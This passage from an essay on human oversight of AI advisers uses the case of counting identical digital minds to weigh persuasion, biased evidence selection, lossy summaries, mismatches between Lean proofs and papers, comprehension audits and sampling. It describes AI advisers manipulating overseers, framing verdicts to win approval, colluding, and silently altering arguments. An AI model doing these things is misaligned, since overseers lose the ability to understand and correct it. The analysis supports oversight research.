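Overseers also know they are dealing with AI, whereas the participants were not told. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier research had not found that labelling messages as AI-generated made them less persuasive. *The Thin Line* also found that models could sway people in debates without showing that they understood the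 quality of the arguments, so an adviser's skill at persuading is poor evidence that it understands the subject.

### Changed minds and mistaken minds

Persuasion experiments measure how far people's views move, not whether they move towards the truth. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Some of those who changed their minds may have corrected a mistake, but the proposals had no agreed answers, so nobody can say how many people the AI misled.

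An official's change of mind is evidence for the adviser's claim only if the adviser finds it easier to persuade people of true claims than of false ones. If *H* is the claim that the adviser argues for, then

odds of *H* afterwards = odds of *H* before × P(persuaded | *H* true) / P(persuaded | *H* false)

Suppose the adviser would persuade the official 48% of the time whether *H* was true or false. The fraction is then 1, and the official's new opinion adds no evidence. If the figures were 60% if *H* was true and 20% if it was false, being persuaded should raise confidence in *H* from 50% to 75%. All these figures are illustrative.

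Researchers can estimate both probabilities for factual questions but not for the copies. But they could have one AI argue one side to a group of officials and the other side to a similar group. If it persuaded both groups equally well, that would suggest its skill mattered more than the merits of the case. A difference would be harder to interpret, because officials may find the wrong side more appealing.

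### What would protect the overseer?

An adviser that showed evidence without conclusions would not be telling the official what to think, and this kind of help at first improved people's fact-checking in Jain and colleagues' experiment. But the adviser could still influence the official by choosing which evidence to show. Suppose there are 20 relevant cases about identical minds, ten favouring each view, and the adviser shows five that all favour counting the copies as one. Five cases chosen at random would all favour that view only 1.6% of the time, so an official who took them for a fair sample would find them very convincing. Someone else would have to choose the cases or check how the adviser chose them.

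Shared evidence also does not guarantee agreement. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikani and Sicilia, 2026) describes models in which people with different background assumptions rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Two officials might read the same evidence about copied pain and reach opposite conclusions without discovering which assumption divided them, when an explanation of the reasoning could have shown them. Without that reasoning, officials must also construct the argument themselves, which they may have needed the AI's help to do.

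The public body might instead ask several AI systems to explain the case separately, so that no single system controls what the official reads. If only two of five explanations mention copied pain, the official can see that the other three left it out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* warns that using AI systems that don't collude may work no better than AI debate, whose effectiveness is uncertain, and that the systems may not have been set up to catch each other's lies. Five explanations also take longer to read than one, and an official who copes by counting how many systems favour each side is relying on verdicts again.

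Varying the order and wording could reveal the problem in Carlsmith's example. The public body could randomly split a large group of overseers so that one half reads the comparison with the novel first and the other half reads the description of copied pain first. If 70% of one half and 40% of the other said that the copies count as one, the order would affect the answers of at least about 30% of the overseers. The 55% average would not be neutral, because it would depend on which two versions someone had decided to test. The test would also make learning harder, because everyone in each half has to read the same text and the adviser cannot adapt its explanation to what a particular person finds confusing.

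Time for reflection may help because persuasion fades. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. But few decisions can wait that long, and people may forget good reasons along with bad ones. An official who has forgotten the case of copied pain, for example, has lost some protection against the adviser's next argument.

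Slowing the conversation itself would be a shorter delay. Doing so removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters, but people's ratings of how much they had learned were also about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. It is unclear how much real learning they lost, because false claims had also made people feel that they were learning.

Officials could also discuss the case among themselves, without AI. One might notice that another had accepted a premise only because the adviser had phrased it well. This would help less if they had all learned about digital minds from the same adviser. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points out that an AI could also influence an official's allies and sources of information, and that people have a poor record of abandoning beliefs shared by trusted people around them. People who have never used the adviser would bring a more independent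 view, but they would know less about the subject, and the others would have to explain it using what the adviser had taught.

### Does a bare verdict avoid the problem?

An official who reads only "Count the million as one" has seen no story or comparison that could reshape their values. If someone later challenges the decision, the official can reconsider it with much the same judgment they had before, which is an advantage of oversight by verdict. But an official whom the adviser has taught badly may review the decision using the same mistaken assumption that they used to make it.

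Low-bandwidth overseers get similar protection by reading very little, but *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that such an "impoverished overseer" probably understands too little to remain corrigible.

But even a one-sentence verdict can influence the official through its wording. "Count the million copies as one" and "Give no weight to 999,999 of the million copies" could describe the same policy. Suppose 80% of officials would approve the first and 40% the second. An adviser trained to win approval would learn to use the first, and the official would see no premises that might make them suspicious.

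The adviser may also have to choose which decisions to bring to the official. Carlsmith notes that deciding whether to ask for help can itself raise the question the AI needs help with. An adviser that wrongly considered its treatment of copied minds uncontroversial might never mention it, so the official would have no chance to approve or reject it.

The public body could take some of these choices away from the adviser by writing a standard form for its reports. The form might require the adviser to state, always in the same words, how many minds each recommendation would affect. But whoever writes the form would have to decide whether a million identical copies count as a million minds or as one.

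## What can oversight by verdict and summary still catch?

A standard form would protect the official from much of the adviser's persuasion, but it would also hide most of the adviser's reasoning. An official who reads only verdicts or summaries can still catch some mistakes, and the case for asking less of overseers depends on which mistakes those are.

### The case for asking less

People already rely on many things they can't follow. Most people who trust a blood test could not explain how it works. The philosopher John Hardwig made this point about experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing a result required having all the evidence for it, nobody would know that experiment's result. Hardwig concluded that people can have good reason to believe something because they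 have good reason to think that others have the evidence, and that insisting on thinking for oneself in such cases can be irrational.

Sometimes even experts lack an explanation. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out that grandmasters trust chess programs whose moves make no sense to them, because the programs are plainly better. Millions of people have taken metformin for diabetes, though nobody fully understands how it works. But the programs win games, and metformin went through animal studies and clinical trials, so there is evidence for both that doesn't depend on an explanation. The essay itself concludes that people should work harder to make AI's discoveries understandable, since they can't turn a discovery into a treatment or policy if they can't interpret it.

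Overseers can also slow down good work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training of GPT-2, an early language model, by hand. He then let an AI agent work on it overnight, and it found adjustments he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever objective measurements exist. He doesn't expect AI's gains to carry over smoothly to "softer" areas, which would include ethics.

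Full understanding doesn't scale either. An official who spent 90 minutes on each disputed premise could study four in a six-hour day. If an adviser issued 100 recommendations a day, each with one disputed premise, the official would have to reject or delay 96% of them, and some people or digital minds would suffer because good advice came too late.

### Verdicts and confidence figures

An overseer who sees only a verdict can catch only mistakes that conflict with something they already believe. If the adviser recommended switching off the three hundred contented minds to save electricity, the official would want to know why. But "count the million as one" may not surprise someone who has never thought about copies. Rejecting surprising verdicts also blocks some correct ones, because a good new moral idea can look as strange as a bad one.

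The official could look for other reasons to trust the adviser. A good record on checkable tasks would show that the adviser is capable, though perhaps not that it has good values. Watching what happens after a decision would reveal unexpected costs or technical faults, but not how many experiences the copies had.

A confidence figure adds some information about where the adviser itself sees doubt. Nobody can test such figures against correct answers in ethics, but an official can still compare them with one another. If an argument needs all three of its premises, then

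P(all three premises are true) ≤ the lowest probability given to any one premise

Suppose the adviser is 95% confident that the copies count as one, but only 70% confident that content alone distinguishes one experience from another. Either it has made a mistake or it has a further argument it hasn't mentioned. The official can spot this problem and ask which it is without understanding the premise. But an adviser that was 98% confident of every premise would pass this test even if the second premise were wrong.

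### What a summary leaves out

Summaries give the overseer more to check. An official might notice that a summary states the cost of only one option, contains a false claim about the computers, or gives reasons unrelated to the conclusion, but would find it much harder to notice omissions.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried using summaries to supervise work too long for people to read. A model based on GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People could compare each summary with the short text it came from, so they could train the model without reading the book. People who had read the books gave 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and 15% a score of 5.

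Current models write much better summaries, but each check still compares a summary only with the text one stage below it, so small losses can build up. If every stage has a 90% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat has only a 66% chance of surviving four stages.

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured one kind of loss in 2025, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original scientific texts, such as "the drug works" in place of "the drug worked in these patients". Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, drew broader conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. The models' summaries were also nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Newer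 models may do better, but an official couldn't tell whether they do from reading one summary.

Similar small changes could remove the disputed premise from the adviser's argument. In this invented example, the adviser summarises its own notes twice:

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | "If only content distinguishes experiences, which philosophers dispute, the copies share one set of experiences and the extra copies add nothing." | |
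| First summary | "Since only content distinguishes experiences, the copies share one set of experiences and the extra copies add nothing." | "If" has become "since", and the dispute has disappeared |
| Second summary | "The copies' experiences are identical, so the extra copies add nothing." | The premise now looks like a description of the copies |

Someone who compared each line with the one above it would probably approve both summaries. The last line isn't plainly false, because "identical" can mean "of the same kind" or "one and the same". The official could require every summary to list its disputed premises, but the adviser would still decide which disputes to mention.

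### Agreement and consistency

Comparing several independently built models helps with mistakes that only one of them makes. For example, three models might each be wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together on only 0.8% of questions. But if half of each model's mistakes come from a source they all share, the three will be wrong together on about 10%:

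0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

The first term covers the questions on which the shared source misleads all three models. The second covers the remaining 90% of questions, where each model has a one-in-nine chance of making a separate mistake. Agreement between the models therefore removes nearly all of the separate mistakes but none of the shared ones.

An official can also compare one adviser's answers to related questions. Suppose the adviser says the following, in separate conversations:

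- Three hundred varied minds are better than a million identical copies.
- A million copies that each listen to different music are better than three hundred varied minds.
- It makes no moral difference whether the copies listen to different music.

The first two answers imply that the music makes the copies' lives together much more valuable, which contradicts the third. A program could find contradictions like this across thousands of cases without anyone working out which answer is wrong.

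Other checks require a view about values. An adviser that counts identical contented copies as one but suffering copies separately contradicts itself only if pleasure and pain should count the same way, which some people might deny. Whoever writes the check has to decide which answers should match, so they need some understanding of the subject. An adviser that always counted identical copies as one would pass all these checks, but its answers would be wrong if Bostrom is right.

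### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics in 2026 shows what can happen when correct answers arrive faster than people can understand them. In June, more than 3,000 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which urges researchers to verify AI-generated work and cite it properly (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, an unreleased model developed the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems by September 21.

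On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes. An expert who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to study them all.

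Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

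Some of the papers were hard to evaluate. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The mathematician also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess the results, and its response described at least one of the high-profile ones as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the proof has two conflicting AI verdicts and no good way to choose between them.

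Many mathematicians objected to more than the mistakes. In September, 25 leading mathematicians signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding. They warned that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*.

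Others were delighted. In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a person who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would instantly have won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas spoke of a new era. People may understand these results later, and a correct theorem gives them a place to start even if nobody understands it yet.

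In August, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, while stating that AI had generated the arguments. Mathematicians have traditionally expected more. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

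AGMAI is a group of nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that OpenAI's response to the open letter prompted the group's formation, but that its members are independent of the company. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Under the recommendations that followed, papers that a mathematician fully understands can go through normal peer review. For papers "not yet understood by anybody", the company should provide formal proofs as far as possible, publish its prompts, say how many comparable problems its model failed to solve, and help pay for people to work out what the results mean. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

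On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so everyone else had only the verdict. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the physicists want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it.

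Better checking could address the mathematicians' complaint about mistakes, but not their complaint about understanding. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only the residue of that work. An official who only needs a correct theorem about how to schedule the copies' computers can ignore this point. It is harder to ignore in ethics if Carlsmith is right that a good answer may be one that people would endorse on reflection.

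### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

The strongest argument for relying on formal checks is that they can succeed where expert readers fail. The mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on the proof and could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

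When Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem written in Lean follows from its definitions and assumptions. Nobody has to follow the steps, but someone has to read the theorem and the definitions to check that they express the intended claim. This could reduce the reading from hundreds of pages to a few. The reader should also check that the author hasn't added assumptions or used Lean's keyword for skipping a step.

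A Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of a true claim and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original would have accepted a bad argument.

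They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Let |G|ᵣ be the largest size that a function G and its derivatives up to order *r* can reach. One step in the paper claims that

|N⁻¹F|ₘ ≤ C × |F|ₘ₊₄

but the closest result in the Lean code has *m* + 5 in place of *m* + 4. It needs control over one more derivative, so it is a weaker result. In another place, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

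Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no automatic procedure can guarantee a faithful translation every time. This result concerns the hardest possible texts, and it is still possible to translate a particular paper well.

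### When laboratories stop reading the code

Tests can also help people check software, but they give a weaker guarantee than a Lean proof because they cover only the situations their author thought of. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers found AI-written code difficult to review, and some treated test results as guarantees that it was correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

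AI companies now approve much of their own work without reading all of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Bodkin and colleagues quote a definition in which Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that the person can do this without understanding the work. But the definition also allows for a person who does understand it, and correcting a project's course requires some idea of where it should go.

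An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon has said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced, although people were still reading the code about a generation of models earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has said that the company is moving towards a stage where Claude starts most of the work itself, with hundreds or thousands of agents running at once while people set the aims and look into exceptions.

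The companies have a practical reason for this, since Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. But an Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Someone who rejects code that fails good tests prevents some faults even without understanding the code, so Bodkin and colleagues go too far when they call approval without comprehension meaningless. A second copy of the same model is a weaker safeguard, since it may share the first copy's blind spots. The companies publish how often people intervene in the agents' work, but those figures don't distinguish someone who understood a problem from someone who noticed only that the output looked wrong.

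Some of this code also contains value judgments. If Claude wrote a program to score another model's moral answers, tests could show that the program applied its scoring rule correctly, but not that the rule rewarded good answers.

### Why value arguments have no proof checker

A developer could write the adviser's argument in Lean. Let E(X) be the experiences of a group of minds X, and V(X) their value:

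1. V(X) depends only on E(X).
2. E(a million identical copies) = E(one copy).
3. Therefore V(a million identical copies) = V(one copy).

Lean would accept this, because the conclusion follows from the first two lines. But it would treat those lines as assumptions, without checking whether they are true. Mathematicians mostly agree on the assumptions they start from, while Bostrom and Zuboff disagree about the second line.

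Writing the argument in Lean would still help. Lean would not accept the conclusion until someone stated the premise about value that the adviser left out, which the first line now states. The developer would also have to give "the same experience" a single meaning. The official would then learn about the missing premise and the ambiguity without having to find them.

But somebody has to choose that meaning, and the choice can decide the dispute. If E(X) is a set, repeated items count only once, so {e, e, e} is the same as {e}. If it is a list with one entry for each mind, [e, e, e] has three entries and [e] has one. With a list, and the assumption that each entry adds the same value, Lean would instead certify that the million copies are worth a million times as much as one. The choice looks like a technical detail, and an AI translating the argument might make it without telling anyone,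 much as GPT-6 Astra corrected the factorisation.

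## Can the two responses be combined?

People could study only some of the technical choices that decide moral questions. One compromise is to require understanding in some cases and accept verdicts in the rest. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *oversight gap* for the difference between how much oversight an activity needs and how much it gets. The compromise tries to narrow that gap by using people's limited capacity for understanding on the cases where it does the most good. An organisation could pick those cases at random, pick the ones the AI is unsure about (as Jain and colleagues did), or pick the ones where a mistake would do the most harm.

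A combined response could also divide the work between people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone can override a single output, from systemic oversight, in which others look for problems across many outputs and change the system. The official might accept most of the adviser's verdicts while a colleague spends a month examining the premise that only content distinguishes experiences, because many of the verdicts rely on that premise.

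### Examining the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a detailed version of this compromise for companies that use AI to do AI research. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it:

1. The auditors choose a *contribution*, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They pick some at random and others because nobody seems to have looked at them closely.
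2. They study the contribution before telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions.
4. The auditors grade the group. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. A gap in a less important area can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline, but one critical gap is enough for a failure.
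5. After a failure, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, even for internal use. Work resumes once they have shown that they understand it.

If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. Contributors can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during an appeal.

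The auditors expect different depths of understanding for different parts of the work. The last column of this table is invented, to adapt it to the case of the copies.

| Depth | What it covers in AI research | What it might cover for the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions | What each premise means, what it implies and how the conclusion follows |
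| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | Bostrom's and Zuboff's arguments, and the facts about the computers |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, which nobody fully understands | Why the adviser's training led it to favour one view |

In a fictional example, a team has built a program that compares versions of a model and promotes the best one. The team describes the design well. An auditor then asks what happens when a test run stops early, and the team's leader says the program excludes that run. The program actually replaces the missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished run could win. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every change to the code. A fixed list of questions might have missed the problem, because the auditor found it only by following up on an answer.

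### Is human review declining?

Bodkin and colleagues support their proposal with data from 2,135 public code repositories used in AI development. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the nine months to June 2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers made 3.96 comments per thousand lines in early 2024. By June 2026 they made 1.82 on changes with no detectable use of AI, and 1.44 on changes with it.

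The changes had also become longer, so this may overstate how much attention fell. In the same data, comments per reviewed change fell by about a quarter for changes without detectable AI use, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to 1.10 in June 2026. The share of these changes reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at around 80%. For a small group of accounts that submit changes in bulk, that share fell from about half to 20%, though only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

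A comment is also a weak sign of understanding. Reviewers may write fewer comments because automated checks have already caught the simple mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that public projects differ from the companies' private work, and that their figures undercount AI use. The data suggest that reviewers' attention is stretched, but don't measure how well anyone understands the code.

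Nobody has yet tried the audits in a company, and the grading rules are untested. Qualified auditors are scarce, and most depend on the companies' cooperation. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from staff. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at finding gaps.

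### How much understanding is enough?

Bodkin and colleagues build on a proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, for a minimum level of understanding that they call the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. Below it, a person can still approve an AI's work, but the approval is only a formality. To stay above it, a person must be able to do three things without AI:

- find unsupported steps and contradictions in the AI's output
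- rebuild the reasoning under time pressure
- recognise when evidence is missing or the risk is too great to go on.

Strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. An overseer needs to recognise when to stop, an ability that Hills's account of moral understanding doesn't include. An official might explain the copies argument well and still not see that the public body should wait before acting on it.

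Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once overseers' understanding falls too low, because good AI output hides the decline until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure such a collapse or say where the threshold lies in any field. If an overseer can't reach the threshold, they say the organisation should redesign the system, narrow the person's role or give the responsibility to someone better able to handle it.

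Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a different standard. It requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that enables overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Mitchell and colleagues list further requirements, including that overseers can interpret the system's output, watch for their own over-reliance and override the system. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of defining effective oversight.

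Understanding a system's limitations is different from understanding its arguments. An official could know that the adviser forecasts well, that nobody can test its ethics and that it often sounds too sure, yet be unable to explain why it counts the copies as one. That knowledge would still help the official decide which verdicts to examine more closely, so a combined approach needs both kinds of understanding.

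### Can people keep the skill if they rarely use it?

Combining the two responses assumes that people who accept most of an AI's verdicts can still evaluate the few arguments they examine. Mitchell and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in a 1983 paper on the "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention. If developers treat these approvals as signs of success and train on them, the agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim.

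An official who accepts 95% of the adviser's recommendations unread might therefore get worse at examining the other 5%. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and an early study of people writing essays with AI, while Shen and Tamkin tested people learning something new rather than experts who might be losing a skill.

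People may also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that search engine users still evaluate the results, whereas people supervising an agent authorise its actions while trying to follow a long plan. They add that AI is changing too fast for people's habits to keep up.

They suggest several ways to keep overseers in practice. Overseers can regularly do the work without AI and record their own view before seeing the AI's. Organisations can also plant known errors in the AI's output and give overseers who miss them a break or more training. The official might judge a few cases alone each month and receive some arguments with a deliberately broken step. Such tests also let managers watch their staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could misuse the results in performance reviews.

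### What would an audit of value arguments have to change?

The auditors in Bodkin and colleagues' scheme must be as well qualified as experts in the field. Such people exist for software, but an auditor may be no better than the official at following a very capable adviser's argument about ethics. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a point at which an AI is so much more capable than an oversight body that the body can no longer evaluate it independently. Even full access to the AI's reasoning wouldn't help if no human could follow it.

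Examiners who use the adviser to prepare could also adopt its mistakes. The public body could instead appoint one examiner who agrees with Bostrom and another who agrees with Zuboff, and have both prepare without the adviser. They wouldn't need to settle the dispute to find out whether the official can state the best objection to each side. But both might miss a consideration that only the adviser has discovered.

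The meaning of a pass would have to change too. In another of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional cases, an engineer dismisses an odd test result as an outlier without good grounds. The engineer still passes, because the audit allows errors of scientific judgment from people who can explain what they did and reason about it. This is sensible in research, where further tests can expose the error. But an official who explained the adviser's argument perfectly and wrongly accepted its second premise would also pass, and no test would expose that mistake. An audit of value arguments should therefore report separately on whether the official understands the argument and whether the examiners find its disputed premises well supported.

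The rule that excuses people from explaining what nobody in the field understands could also let an official avoid discussing whether identical brains have one experience or two, since philosophers haven't settled that question. The examiners could instead ask how the recommendation would change if the second premise were false. Anyone who understands the argument should be able to answer that without knowing which side is right.

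### What sampling catches and what it misses

Suppose that examiners study a random share *f* of the adviser's arguments in depth, and that each examination of a flawed argument finds the flaw with probability *d*. If there are *q* flawed arguments, and the chances are independent, then

P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − fd)^q

For example, the public body might examine 5% of arguments and find 60% of the flaws in those it examines. These figures are illustrative.

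| Number of flawed arguments | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 46% |
| 100 | 95% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to find a mistake that the adviser keeps making. Once the examiners have found it, they can look for it in other arguments and correct the policies that rely on it. But if a flaw occurs only once, they have a 97% chance of missing it.

Bodkin and colleagues similarly calculate that if a quarter of a company's contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that an audit always detects a failure. If audits detected only 60% of failures, the company would need 29 for the same chance.

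Repeated mistakes may also be harder to catch than the table suggests. Suppose the adviser makes the same moral mistake in twenty arguments, and there is a 60% chance that the examiners can recognise that type of mistake at all. The chance of catching it is then

d × [1 − (1 − f)^q] = 0.6 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 38%

This chance can't rise above 60%, no matter how many arguments the examiners study. This situation is the more likely one if the examiners all share a mistaken intuition about copied minds.

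### Reserving understanding for what can't be undone

Sampling will probably miss a mistake that happens only once, so the public body could require an examination before every irreversible decision. The examination would have to come first because a company can withdraw a program after an audit, but nobody can undo an irreversible decision.

Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a year, the public body can examine 50, and ten are irreversible. Examining all ten raises the chance of catching a flaw in any one of them from 3% to 60%. The other 40 examinations cover about 4% of the remaining recommendations, so the chance of catching at least one of twenty flawed arguments there falls from 46% to 39%. A second examiner would raise the chance of catching a flaw in an irreversible recommendation from 60% to 84% if the two missed flaws independently, but would add less if they had the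 same blind spots.

The rule is only safe if most other mistakes are recoverable. Carlsmith gives several reasons to think so, besides the fact that people already live with many philosophical mistakes. The most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, don't take sophisticated philosophy to recognise as bad. An AI's concepts also only need to work in the situations it actually meets. An AI that tries to be honest, but doesn't try to be as honest as possible, is less likely to reach strange cases where its idea of honesty differs from ours.

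Carlsmith also argues that unusual cases often matter less. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive. But the features that make the pattern a doubtful case also mean it has less of what that person values in ordinary living things.

This last argument doesn't work well for the copies. If Bostrom is right, each of the million copies has experiences as real as anyone's, so the stakes are no smaller because the case is unusual.

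It may also be hard to tell which decisions are irreversible. Carlsmith points out that a wrong answer could do permanent damage just by going uncorrected for too long. With the copies, whether a decision is reversible depends on the disputed premise. Suppose the million copies are already running and the adviser recommends deleting all but one to save electricity. On the adviser's view, the deletion loses nothing, and the public body can make more copies later. On Bostrom's view, it ends 999,999 streams of experience, and making new copies later would not restore what those minds would have experienced in the meantime.

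The public body could treat a decision as irreversible if any serious view implies that it is. That would be safer but would send more cases to the examiners. If the body instead let the adviser sort the decisions, and the adviser recognised only half of the irreversible ones, the chance of catching a flaw in an irreversible decision would fall from 60% to about 31%.

Decisions that are reversible individually can become hard to reverse together. A public body could easily repeal one policy that counts identical copies as one. Once a hundred policies use that rule, budgets, contracts and other laws may depend on it, and changing it could be very difficult. So the examiners should also look at premises that many small decisions share. Even when a policy is easy to repeal, repealing it doesn't undo the suffering it has already caused. Carlsmith's test is whether a mistake permanently harms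 civilisation's prospects, and many serious wrongs would not do that.

### Waiting until people catch up

If nobody understands the argument for an irreversible decision, the public body can postpone the decision. Carlsmith suggests a way to make such delays useful. People would first build AI systems that don't go rogue and use them for tasks that need less exact philosophical judgment. They could then use those systems to develop better help with the sensitive questions, such as AI that reasons more like people do, or *whole brain emulation* (running a detailed model of a human brain on a computer). Questions about manipulation remain an exception.

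A simple test is that waiting is worthwhile when

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

If waiting would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 40% to 25%, it is worthwhile when a wrong decision would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay.

People would have trouble agreeing on *L* in the case of the copies. If the adviser is right, choosing the million copies over the three hundred varied minds loses 299*v*. If ordinary addition is right, choosing the three hundred loses 999,700*v*. The value of waiting therefore depends on the dispute that the public body is waiting to resolve.

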